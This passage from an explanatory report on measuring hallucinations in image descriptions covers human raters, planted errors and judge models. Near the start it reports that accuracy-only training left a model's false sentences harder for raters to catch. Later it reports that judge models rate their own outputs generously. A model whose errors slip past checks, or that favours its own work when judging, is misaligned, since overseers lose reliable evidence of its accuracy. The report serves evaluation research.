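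All three versions described the same pictures, and the researchers picked 100 false sentences from each version. Ten people then judged whether each sentence matched its picture, without knowing which version produced it.

| Version | Correct answers on elusive items | False sentences caught | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 56.8% | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
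| Also penalised for hard-to-check errors | 65.1% | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

Accuracy-only training made the model better at answering questions, but people caught fewer of the false sentences it still wrote. Whether this leaves readers worse off depends on how many errors the training removed. On the dataset's test questions, wrong answers fell from 39% to 23%, which would more than make up for the lower detection rate.

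The result is less reassuring for descriptions, where the share with an invented object fell only from 29.6% to 28.8% on CHAIR, the 2018 measure of invented objects. If raters missed the error in 30% of these descriptions before training and 40% after, the share of all descriptions with an unnoticed error would rise from about 9% to 12%. This estimate is rough because CHAIR covers only objects and the detection rates come from other pictures.

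The blinded test used only 100 sentences per version, so if the ten raters tended to agree about each sentence, the fall from 70% to 60% could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 60% and 77.2%. The test also covered only one fairly small model, prompted to describe each picture "boldly" and guess at ambiguous details. Other models and ordinary prompts may produce different errors.

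The raters' task was also unusual. They judged sentences in isolation and spent about 12 seconds on each. Only about one sentence in eleven was true, so a suspicious rater would have done well, and the detection rates do not show how often raters rejected true sentences. Someone reading a pleasant story has less reason to be suspicious and would probably catch fewer errors. A rater with several minutes and instructions to check every sentence might catch more.

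### Why extra raters help less than expected

If three raters work independently and each catches 70% of errors, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If each catches only 40%, the chance rises to 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the team would need six raters to bring it below 5%. For an error like the wooden boat, which 20% of people catch, the team would need 14.

Raters' misses are correlated because some errors are harder than others for everyone. Suppose a rater has a 95% chance of catching each error in the easy half and a 45% chance of catching each error in the hard half. The average is still 70%, but all three raters miss about 8.3% of the errors, about three times as many as if their misses were independent. Nearly all of these are hard errors.

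Raters also share expectations, such as that boats are often wooden, so the same mistake can seem right to all of them. Giving raters different jobs might help more than adding more raters for the same job, though this has not been tested directly. One rater could list what is in each photograph before reading the story, another could check only the verbs, and a third could check whether the same person appears in two photographs.

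### Errors that both texts share

If both barbecue stories wrongly say "They grilled steaks", the error favours neither story, so the win rate would be the same if both had correctly said "hot dogs". Shared errors are a particular risk when a team compares two versions of one model, but unrelated models can also make the same likely guess.

Raters would notice the steaks when answering the first question on the barbecue form, because it has them check each story against the photographs before comparing the two stories. A team that collects only preferences should at least have someone check a random sample of the winning texts against the images.

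Comparison can help when the texts differ. If one story says "steaks" and the other "hot dogs", at least one must be wrong about photograph 2, and the rater knows to check that detail. The best evidence that differences prompt suspicion comes from a study of 15 blind or low-vision people. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked them to point out unreliable claims about nine images, with up to four minutes for each.

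Participants received one description for some images and nine for others, with three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a third condition, software merged the same nine descriptions into one that kept the variants and added a summary of agreements and disagreements. Each condition covered 45 trials.

| Result | One description | List of nine | Merged, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
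| False claims correctly reported | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims correctly reported | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Leaving aside opinions and irrelevant comments, 78% of participants' reports were correct with one description, 80% with the list and 88% with the merged version, so participants did not simply become suspicious of everything. The number of reports also rose, but nine descriptions usually contain more false claims than one, so the figures do not measure what share of the errors participants found.

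A difference between descriptions prompted 97 of the 101 reports in the list condition, which leaves little protection against an error that appears in all nine descriptions. One participant said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure", although models can agree on something false. Differences could also mislead raters. Another participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the descriptions mentioned it.

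Sighted raters can settle such cases by checking the picture, so differences should be more useful to them, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. A team could highlight the details that differ between two stories, but raters might then skip everything else. Showing the highlights only after raters have checked each story once would be safer.

### Longer texts

Cheng and colleagues compared the human votes in CapArena with a rule that always chose the longer description. The rule matched the votes 58.5% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 68.3% of the time. It matched more votes when the competitors were most unequal (67.2%) than when they were closest (52.1%), and agreement between annotators followed the same pattern.

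A rule that doesn't use the picture therefore does surprisingly well, but this does not prove that raters are biased towards length. Annotators had instructions to reward coverage, and a longer description has room for more correct details. Better models may also happen to write longer descriptions.

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding words without adding anything useful. For instance, some raters could see the original Story A, and others a version padded with two sentences about how people everywhere enjoy barbecues. If the padded version won more often against the same competing story, raters would be rewarding length itself.

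A team can also split its existing results by story length. Suppose System A's 48 wins in 80 untied pairs consist of 30 wins in the 40 pairs where its story was longer (75%) and 18 wins in the 40 where it was shorter (45%). Its overall lead would then depend on the longer stories, and the team should check whether their extra sentences contain useful detail.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people preferred longer written answers to text-only prompts, but only until repetition became a problem.

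### Confident and fluent texts

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They told language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or gave them no instruction about style. Crowd workers checked the answers for factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
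|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are uncertain because they checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what the study was about. Still, the small sample doesn't easily explain such a large gap between the researchers and the crowd workers on authoritative answers.

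The answers contained no pictures, and looking up a fact is harder than checking whether two men have a guitar. The effect may therefore be smaller for plainly visible details and matter more for those that need a close look, like the wooden boat. Participants in the study with blind users also relied on tone. When they had only one description, uncertain wording prompted five of their 24 reports. One participant trusted a chart description because it sounded factual, although it contained serious errors.

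A single overall score can hide factual errors even when raters notice them. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark ten types of error in 900 answers and a separate group score the same answers from 1 to 5. They estimated that refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. This is another reason to ask raters about false details separately.

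The order of the questions matters too. Raters who marked errors before giving an overall score gave scores more closely related to those errors than raters who gave only a score. The barbecue form asks about errors first, so it probably has the same effect.

Asking about each kind of error separately does not fully stop one judgement from influencing another. To check whether workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but despite instructions to judge each kind of error separately, they were also more likely to call it factually wrong, although its facts were no worse. A rater annoyed by the firewood sentence in Story B might likewise be too quick to doubt the red jacket. Having one group judge relevance and another judge accuracy would prevent this.

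Breaking both stories into plain statements before raters check them could reduce the influence of style. "Two men played guitar as the fire crackled" would become "Two men played guitar" and "The fire crackled." Raters would still need the full stories to judge which is better and to check who "she" or "they" refers to.

### What experts notice

Some errors are hard to spot only for people without the right training. Most people cannot tell whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around a lung, so researchers who compare X-ray reports recruit radiologists. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists judged six reports for each of 478 patients, including the original radiologist's report and one from each of five models. They did not know the source of each report, and they answered separate questions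 about clarity, hallucination and missed findings.

| Source of report | Median words | Rated clear | Contained a hallucination | Serious, unacceptable miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 78.1% | 0.1% | 13.9% |
| AIRead | 10 | 82.9% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 88.0% | 11.0% | 43.0% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 24.5% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 69.7% | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 88.4% | 12.3% | 25.9% |

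Lingshu and MedVersa had the clearest reports and also the most serious misses. Separate questions let the readers record that a report was both easy to read and wrong. The hallucination column is narrower than usual and covers only statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. A false report of a collapsed lung would count as a diagnostic error. AIRead did better than the original reports on both clarity and misses, but its maker, Soombit.ai, is among the authors' affiliations.

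The first row shows that experts also overlook things. The three readers found serious, unacceptable misses in 13.9% of their judgements of reports that other radiologists had written during normal work. *ReXErr (2024)*, which presents a method for creating errors in radiology reports, states that references to a nonexistent earlier scan are easier to detect, while false findings and omissions often go unnoticed.

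Experts also differ in what they prefer. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, showed two radiologists per case a pair of chest X-ray reports, one written by a model and one by a radiologist. At least one of the two preferred the model's report in more than 60% of cases. This is weak evidence in the model's favour, because if both radiologists had tossed a coin, at least one would have chosen the model's report 75% of the time.

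A second task, in which radiologists corrected single reports, was more informative about errors. They gave a reason for each correction and said whether the error was clinically significant. The most common errors in the model's reports involved the finding itself and its location, while those in the human reports involved the finding and its severity.

In other studies, the result depended on who judged or what they were asked:

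- Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, had clinicians rate the conclusions of 200 cancer scan reports. Radiologists marked down those by a general-purpose model, but cancer doctors showed no significant preference.
- In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, physicians preferred the radiologist's report in 74% of evaluations, but in 81% they judged the AI version better suited to patients.
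- In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a study of spine scans, a radiologist and two trainees rated human reports higher on nearly every criterion.

A team should therefore choose experts who can see the errors that matter, and tell them who will read the text.

### Making raters look again

Some raters limited to 15 or 20 seconds probably ran out of time, and a longer limit would help them. But raters who accept a claim in two seconds wouldn't use the extra time. They need a reason to look at the picture again, so the form could ask them to click on the part of the photograph that supports each sentence. For "They grilled steaks", a rater would have to click on the food and would probably notice the hot dog.

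Raters should also be able to enlarge the photographs, because a thumbnail is too small to show what a boat is made of. None of the studies above compared raters with and without zoom or clicking, so the case for both rests on practical reasoning. A team could test them in a pilot by giving them to half its raters.

Guessing rarely works in span marking, where the rater has to pick out the wrong word, but it is right half the time when the rater only has to say whether a sentence is true or false. Marking also shows whether the rater found the actual error or objected to something else. If the error in "Two men in red jackets played guitar" is the guitar, a rater might miss it and reject the sentence because of the jackets.

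### Testing raters with planted errors

A team can measure what its raters miss by planting errors. It takes a set of accurate stories, changes a detail in some of them, and mixes the whole set in with the stories being rated. Some should stay unchanged, because a rater who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The team must leave the whole set out of the win rate.

The results give a detection rate, *d*, and a false-alarm rate, *f*. If raters flag a share *q* of a system's stories, the true share with errors is approximately

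$$\frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

In the invented study, reviewers found contradicted details in 34% of System A's stories and 19% of System B's. Suppose we test the reviewers with planted errors and find that they flag 70% of stories with an error and wrongly flag 5% of those without one. Correcting for these rates raises the estimates to about 45% for System A and 22% for System B, which widens the gap from 15 percentage points to about 23.

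This calculation assumes that both systems' errors are equally easy to spot. The results for the three versions of LLaVA-OneVision suggest that this is not always true. If raters flagged only 36% of the System B stories that contained errors, the two systems would have about the same true error rate. To check, the team could have a few people search a small sample of each system's stories slowly for errors, then see how many of those errors the ordinary raters had caught.

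The planted errors need to resemble real ones. Replacing the hot dog with an elephant would test only whether a rater was paying attention. Crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues scored an answer lower more than 97% of the time when it belonged to another prompt, but workers on the same platform reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found. So passing an easy attention check is poor evidence that a rater can find subtle mistakes.

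A good set of planted errors includes some that fit the scene, such as steaks in place of hot dogs, and some that move a detail from one photograph to another. *ReXErr* does something similar for radiology by generating plausible errors of the kinds that people and models make. Real model errors that a careful reviewer has confirmed are even better, though a set of these will leave out any that the reviewer missed.

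Using more planted errors also makes the estimate of a rater's detection rate more precise. A rater who catches 14 of 20 has a detection rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. For a rater who catches 70 of 100, the interval is about 60% to 78%. Few teams can give each rater 100 planted errors, so they will usually have to combine results across raters and use individual scores only to identify people who need more training.

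## Adding automatic checks and model judges

Checking 200 stories sentence by sentence takes people a long time, and they still miss some errors. Software can do some of this checking, with tools that range from word lists that run in seconds to large models that process the text and picture together. Each kind of tool misses different errors.

### Counting objects that are not there

CHAIR, the measure of invented objects that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, has two versions:

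$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with an invented object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Suppose a description of photograph 4 mentions a person, a dog, a chair, a cup, a bottle, a backpack, a bench and a frisbee. If the bench and the frisbee are not in the photograph, the first score is 2/8, or 0.25. If the description has five sentences and both invented objects are in the same one, the second score is 1/5, or 0.2.

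To find the objects, software makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as one item, so it doesn't count it as a dog. It then compares the objects with those that annotators outlined in the picture or people named in captions. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because CHAIR counted too many hallucinations with either one alone. Annotators had outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers had left out many objects that were in the picture.

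CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, including dogs, hot dogs and chairs but not steaks or guitars, so Story B would get a perfect score of 0. CHAIR also does not check colours, numbers or actions.

Rohrbach and colleagues compared CHAIR with human opinion on 500 images, each with captions from five models. Three crowd workers scored the captions for each image from 1 to 5. The overlap score CIDEr had a correlation of 0.282 with the workers' average scores, and adding CHAIR raised it to 0.322. Adding CHAIR to METEOR, another overlap score, raised the correlation from 0.269 to 0.304. CHAIR therefore added information that the overlap scores lacked, but even the combined scores correlated only weakly with the workers' scores. The workers rated their general preference, so the test does not show how many false objects CHAIR caught.

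### Matching objects by meaning

Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, replaced CHAIR's fixed list with a language model. Their method works as follows:

1. The language model lists the visible objects in the caption and in human-written reference captions. An object detector adds what it finds in the picture.
2. A second model scores how close in meaning each object in the caption is to each reference object, from 0 to 1.
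3. Software pairs the objects one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Each object keeps the score of its pair, and the caption gets the lowest of these scores.

If "woman" scored 1.0, "steak" 0.5 and "guitar" 0.2, Story B would score 0.2 and the guitar would be the most likely hallucination. The steaks are harder to catch because steaks and hot dogs are both grilled foods. Petryk and colleagues show a similar miss, in which an invented electric guitar scored high because the references mentioned an acoustic one. ALOHa also ignores hedged objects, such as "possibly a Frisbee", so they don't lower a caption's score.

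On a set of captions in which experts had marked the errors, ALOHa correctly identified a wrong object in 20.3% of the captions that had errors, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. The set included wrong verbs and relations, which neither tool is designed to detect. When the errors swapped one object on CHAIR's list for another, CHAIR scored 79% and ALOHa 40%. With objects from outside the list, ALOHa scored 45% and CHAIR 14%. CHAIR is still a reasonable choice for photographs of objects on its list.

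Both tools depend on reference captions that cover the picture well. A team that has just collected 100 sets of private photographs would have to write such captions.

### Why one score for a whole text misses a false word

CLIPScore needs no references. It uses the CLIP model to turn the picture into one vector, *v*, and the whole text into another, *t*, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

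$$\text{similarity} = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

If the text's vector were the average of the vectors for its 100 words, replacing one word would change only a hundredth of the average, so a false word would barely affect the score. CLIP does something more complicated than averaging, but *ZINA* describes the same problem: the unchanged parts of a long text dominate its vector.

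In *ZINA*, Wada and colleagues had models find and correct the errors in descriptions. On a measure that compared only the corrected words with the right corrections, the weakest model scored 0.9 out of 100 and the best scored 50.4. Yet their edited descriptions received similar CLIPScores, 64.0 and 66.1, so a team using CLIPScore could easily have mistaken the weakest model's almost complete failure for success. Petryk and colleagues also point out that CLIPScore cannot show which word is wrong.

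### Detectors that mark the wrong words

A more useful tool would mark the words "steaks" and "guitar" themselves. Twenty-seven teams tried to build one in 2026 for SHROOM-Visions, the competition that used the SHEEP dataset. Each team's system had to estimate the probability that each character in an answer was part of a hallucination, and name the type of error.

Vázquez and colleagues scored the systems in three ways. The first was the correlation between a system's probability for each character and the share of annotators who had marked it, and the best average across the four languages was 0.58. The second was the same correlation calculated separately for each error type, with a best average of 0.46. The third was the overlap between the characters marked by the system and those marked by at least one annotator, with a best average of 0.51. This overlap is not directly comparable with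 the 0.42 that pairs of SHEEP annotators reached, because the competition pooled all the annotators' marks.

The leading team in English, TÜRKSAT, had several judge models mark each answer, then trained smaller models to reproduce their combined marks. Vroom-Vroom, which led in French, Italian and Chinese, trained models to write out each answer with marks around the suspect words, an error type and a confidence level. The order of the top teams is uncertain. When Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the English test set, TÜRKSAT's place on the correlation by error type ranged from first to tenth.

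In each language, a quarter or more of the test answers contained errors that people had written on purpose, and the training data had no such answers. The teams ranked in broadly the same order on these answers as on random model answers, with rank correlations from 0.58 to 0.91 depending on the language and the score. Their scores often differed between the two sets, especially in English and Chinese. Human-written errors can therefore help a team choose a detector, but they do not show how well it will work on real outputs.

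The systems also missed errors, so an answer they leave unmarked may still contain some. Annotators found no errors in 16% to 26% of the test answers, depending on the language, while the systems marked nothing in 31% to 46%.

### Longer descriptions

Detectors do much worse on long descriptions. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 images, including film stills, posters, charts and computer screens. Gemini 3 Pro described each image in about 200 words on average. Annotators corrected the descriptions with as few changes as possible, and comparing the two versions showed which words had been wrong. There was about one wrong passage for every 117 words.

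The researchers also made a second set by adding errors to the corrected descriptions. One model changed details, and another tried to spot the changes without seeing the image. The researchers discarded the changes it caught, so that finding the rest should require looking at the image. The table shows F1 scores for the exact words, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Real errors | Added errors |
|---|---|---|
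| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

No model came close to finding the real errors reliably. Newer models may do better, but they would need to improve a lot. One description of a screenshot mentioned a Safari icon in a Mac's dock, where it normally sits. The icon was not there, but most of the models accepted the detail, much as a careless rater might accept a mention of steaks in a description of a barbecue.

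The models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but most scored several times higher on the planted errors. A team that tests its detector only on planted errors will therefore probably greatly overestimate how well it works. Such tests may also overstate how well human raters detect errors.

Some of the low scores may reflect copying errors more than difficulty with the images, because each model had to copy out the whole description exactly while adding tags. The detector in *ZINA* avoids this problem by having one model list the wrong words, ordinary code insert the tags, and a second model review each one. It reached an F1 score of 45.2 out of 100, compared with 21.9 for a single model trained to do the whole job and 29.4 for GPT-4o.

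However, Wada and colleagues gave every detector a detailed human description of the picture. GPT-4o scored 27.0 without seeing the picture, so most of its success came from comparing two texts. The *ZINA* detector often missed errors even with the description, and it would probably do worse on photographs that nobody has described.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

Flagging a suspect sentence is easier than finding the exact words that are wrong. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected about 104,000 sentences from model-written captions and had people label each one correct or incorrect. They left out sentences that people could not judge from the image. Each detector received the image with one sentence at a time and scored how well they matched from 0 to 100.

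Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 79.8% across captions from eight models, GPT-5 77.9% and GPT-4o 65.9%. Two older models that measure overall image-text similarity averaged about 52%, little better than guessing.

Better captioning models made errors that were harder to detect. Errors appeared in 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences, compared with 26.6% of those from the older ShareGPT4V. When GPT-5 was used to detect errors, it scored 85.4% on ShareGPT4V's captions but 60.4% on Gemini 3 Pro's, and no detector scored above 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's captions.

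When errors are rare, a detector also raises many false alarms. Suppose 65 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, and a detector catches 70% of them but also flags 25% of the correct ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 80% allows. It would flag about 280 sentences, of which only about 45 would be wrong, and miss the other 20 errors. People would have far less to read, but they would still have to check the flagged sentences.

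Saito and colleagues also found that detectors were weak at judging counts and which way things faced. Detectors gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not they were true, even though they processed each sentence on its own. Opening sentences are often general, which may make them look accurate. People should therefore check the first sentence of a story even when no tool flags it.

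Averaging the scores of two detectors helped in most cases. On GPT-4o's captions, GPT-5 mini alone scored 69.7%, and combining it with a version of Llama 4 raised the result to 73.9%.

### Signals inside the writing model

Some detectors use the model that generated the text rather than a second model. They measure the probability it gave each word, how much attention it paid to the image, or how closely its internal representation of a word matches part of the image. Collecting these signals takes almost no extra computation, but a team using a closed model through a website cannot get most of them.

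In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested seven such methods on six open models, using 5,000 photographs and CHAIR's labels for invented objects. They compared the methods with a rule that rated later words as more likely to be hallucinated, ignoring the image and the meaning of the text. The best method had an average AUROC of 81.3%, and the rule had 79.7%.

This is possible because invented objects tend to come late in a description. To test whether the methods relied on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it closer to the start. Separately, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object in roughly the same place. For two methods based on attention, position explained 93% and 98% of the drop in the object's hallucination score after the deletion. Both methods also worked almost as well when the researchers replaced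 the photograph with a plain grey image.

Then they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. Invented objects now appeared earlier, and the two attention methods did little better than guessing. A story could cause the same problem, since it follows the order of events instead of moving from large objects to small ones. The steaks in Story B appear in the second sentence, where a method that relies on position would be unlikely to flag them.

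The signals may still be useful together. On LLaVA-1.5-13B's descriptions, combining all seven methods with word position raised AUROC to 89%, from 83% for position alone. Anyone considering such a detector should first check that it outperforms word position alone and that its scores change when the image changes.

### Judge models in place of raters

A judge model can also replace the rater in a side-by-side comparison. Cheng and colleagues tested this on their human votes from CapArena. For each pair of descriptions, they checked whether a judge or an automatic score matched the human vote, including ties. They also ranked the systems by each judge's choices and compared that ranking with the human one using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

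| Judge or score | Matched the human vote | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 68.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| Always choose the longer text | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.28 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |

GPT-4o came fairly close to human agreement. It was 7.8 and 6.3 percentage points behind human raters in the two groups of most closely matched systems, 7.0 points behind in the most unequal group, and almost level with them in the remaining one. These figures, from Cheng and colleagues, only partly support their claim that it fell short particularly on closely matched systems.

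GPT-4o ranked the systems much better than it judged single pairs, because random mistakes cancel out over thousands of pairs. A judge model's vote on any one pair of barbecue stories is weak evidence, but it is a cheap way to compare many systems. An automated version of CapArena, which compares a new model with three fixed baseline models on 600 images, costs about $4 per test.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now of mainly historical interest as a judge. The large gap between it and Gemini 3 Pro in HalDec-Bench suggests that newer judges are considerably better at checking captions. Recent tests of judges in related tasks give mixed results:

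- In *Devils in Question Relay*, preferences based on GPT-4.1's scores for captions of sound and video matched human preferences 89% and 87% of the time, only a few points below human agreement. The judge had the same reference lists as the human raters, which made its job easier.
- *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had people and judge models compare generated images by how strongly they expressed a value. The best judge, a Gemini model, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.30 with the human majority, and the other two had 0.14 or less.
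- In *TASTE* (2026), no judge or automatic score matched the majority of five designers on more than 54.3% of pairs of graphic designs, where guessing would give 50%.

The last two tasks depend more on taste than checking for a guitar does, but they still suggest that a judge that does well on one task may not do well on another. A team should therefore compare its judge with human votes on its own stories.

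### How judge models can favour one system

Judge models can prefer a text for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its position. *TASTE* presented each pair of designs in both orders and measured how often the verdict stayed the same after the swap. This rate, which it calls the position-bias rate, ranged from 44% to 87% across judges. The name implies that an unchanged verdict meant choosing the same position. If so, the worst judge chose the same position for 87% of pairs, regardless of which design was there. A team can ask for each judgement twice, with the stories swapped, and count the result as a tie if the preferred story changes.

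Model judges may also call ties less often than people do. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the human majority rated the two images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of judge models did so in 5. If two barbecue stories are equally accurate, such a judge may pick a winner based on a trivial difference.

Favouring particular systems is more serious because extra comparisons do not correct it. A judge that overestimates System A's win rate by four percentage points after 100 pairs will still do so after 10,000. Cheng and colleagues found that every automatic measure overrated some systems and underrated others. On average, GPT-4o's win rates differed from the human win rates by 4.4 percentage points, and METEOR's by 8.2.

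A model judge may score its own writing too generously. In HalDec-Bench, GPT-4o scored its own incorrect sentences higher than Llama 4's. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC was 54.2% on its own captions and at least 75.8% on every other model's. Other detectors also performed poorly on Gemini's captions, so self-preference can explain only part of that drop. Choosing a judge from a different company than the systems it compares is still safer.

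Using several judges does not remove a bias they share. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the judges agreed with each other more often than people did (74% versus 54% of the time), but they mostly disagreed with the people. Judges may also share biases with the model that wrote the text. When Saito and colleagues paired sentences with random images, Llama 4 assigned higher probability to the hallucinated sentences than to the correct ones. A model that strongly associates barbecues with steaks might mention steaks that aren't in the image, and might also fail to flag them when used as a judge.

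Judge models, like human raters, tend to do better at comparing outputs than at scoring them, as *GenArena* (2026) found for generated images and videos. Comparison can miss errors that both stories share, so a team still needs to check each story sentence by sentence.

### Combining the tools with people

The following procedure uses tools to decide where people look first. It is a proposal based on these results, so a team should try it on a small set before relying on it.

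1. Give two detectors from different companies all five photographs, the story and the rules for acceptable inferences. Ask each to list suspect words with a photograph number and a correction. Ask separately for sentences that the story does not need.
2. Collect every sentence that either detector flags, then add a random sample of the unflagged ones.
3. Mix these together and have people check them against the photographs without knowing which system wrote them or which ones the tools flagged.
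4. Use the sample to estimate how many errors remain in the other unflagged sentences.
5. Have different people, who have seen none of the flags, compare the complete stories side by side.

In Story B, the detectors might flag "steaks", "played guitar" and "red jacket", and list the firewood sentence as unnecessary. A person would confirm the first two, reject the third after looking at photograph 3, and agree about the firewood. In Story A, a detector might flag "Anna" despite the rules, and the person would reject that too. CHAIR would flag nothing in either story.

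Suppose the team applies this to the 100 stories from each of System A and System B. The numbers below are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in total | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged sentences | 80 | 60 |
| Flagged sentences that people found to be wrong | 28 | 9 |
| Unflagged sentences | 420 | 440 |
| Unflagged sentences that people checked | 105 | 110 |
| Wrong sentences in this sample | 3 | 4 |
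| Estimated wrong sentences among all unflagged | 12 | 16 |
| Estimated wrong sentences in total | 40 | 25 |

Based on the flags alone, System A has three times as many wrong sentences as System B. Using the sample narrows the gap to 40 against 25, because the tools missed more of System B's errors. This could happen if System B and one of the detectors came from the same family of models, or if System B's mistakes were more subtle.

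Having people check 355 sentences instead of 1,000 makes the estimates less certain. With three errors in a sample of 105, the 95% interval for System A's missed errors runs from about 4 to 34. System B's runs from about 6 to 40. The team could not yet be confident that System A makes more errors, and would need to check more of the unflagged sentences. These totals also leave out errors that people overlooked, but planted errors can help estimate how many there are.

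The side-by-side votes remain a separate result, because a count of flagged words would not have shown that raters preferred System A by 48 to 32. If the team wants a judge model to vote in later rounds, it can first run the judge on these 100 pairs to see how often it matches the raters and whether it leans towards either system. In *LookBack* (2026), human raters compared descriptions only where two automatic methods had chosen different ones. A team could also save time by sending people the pairs on which two judges disagree, as long as it adds a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes that both judges make.
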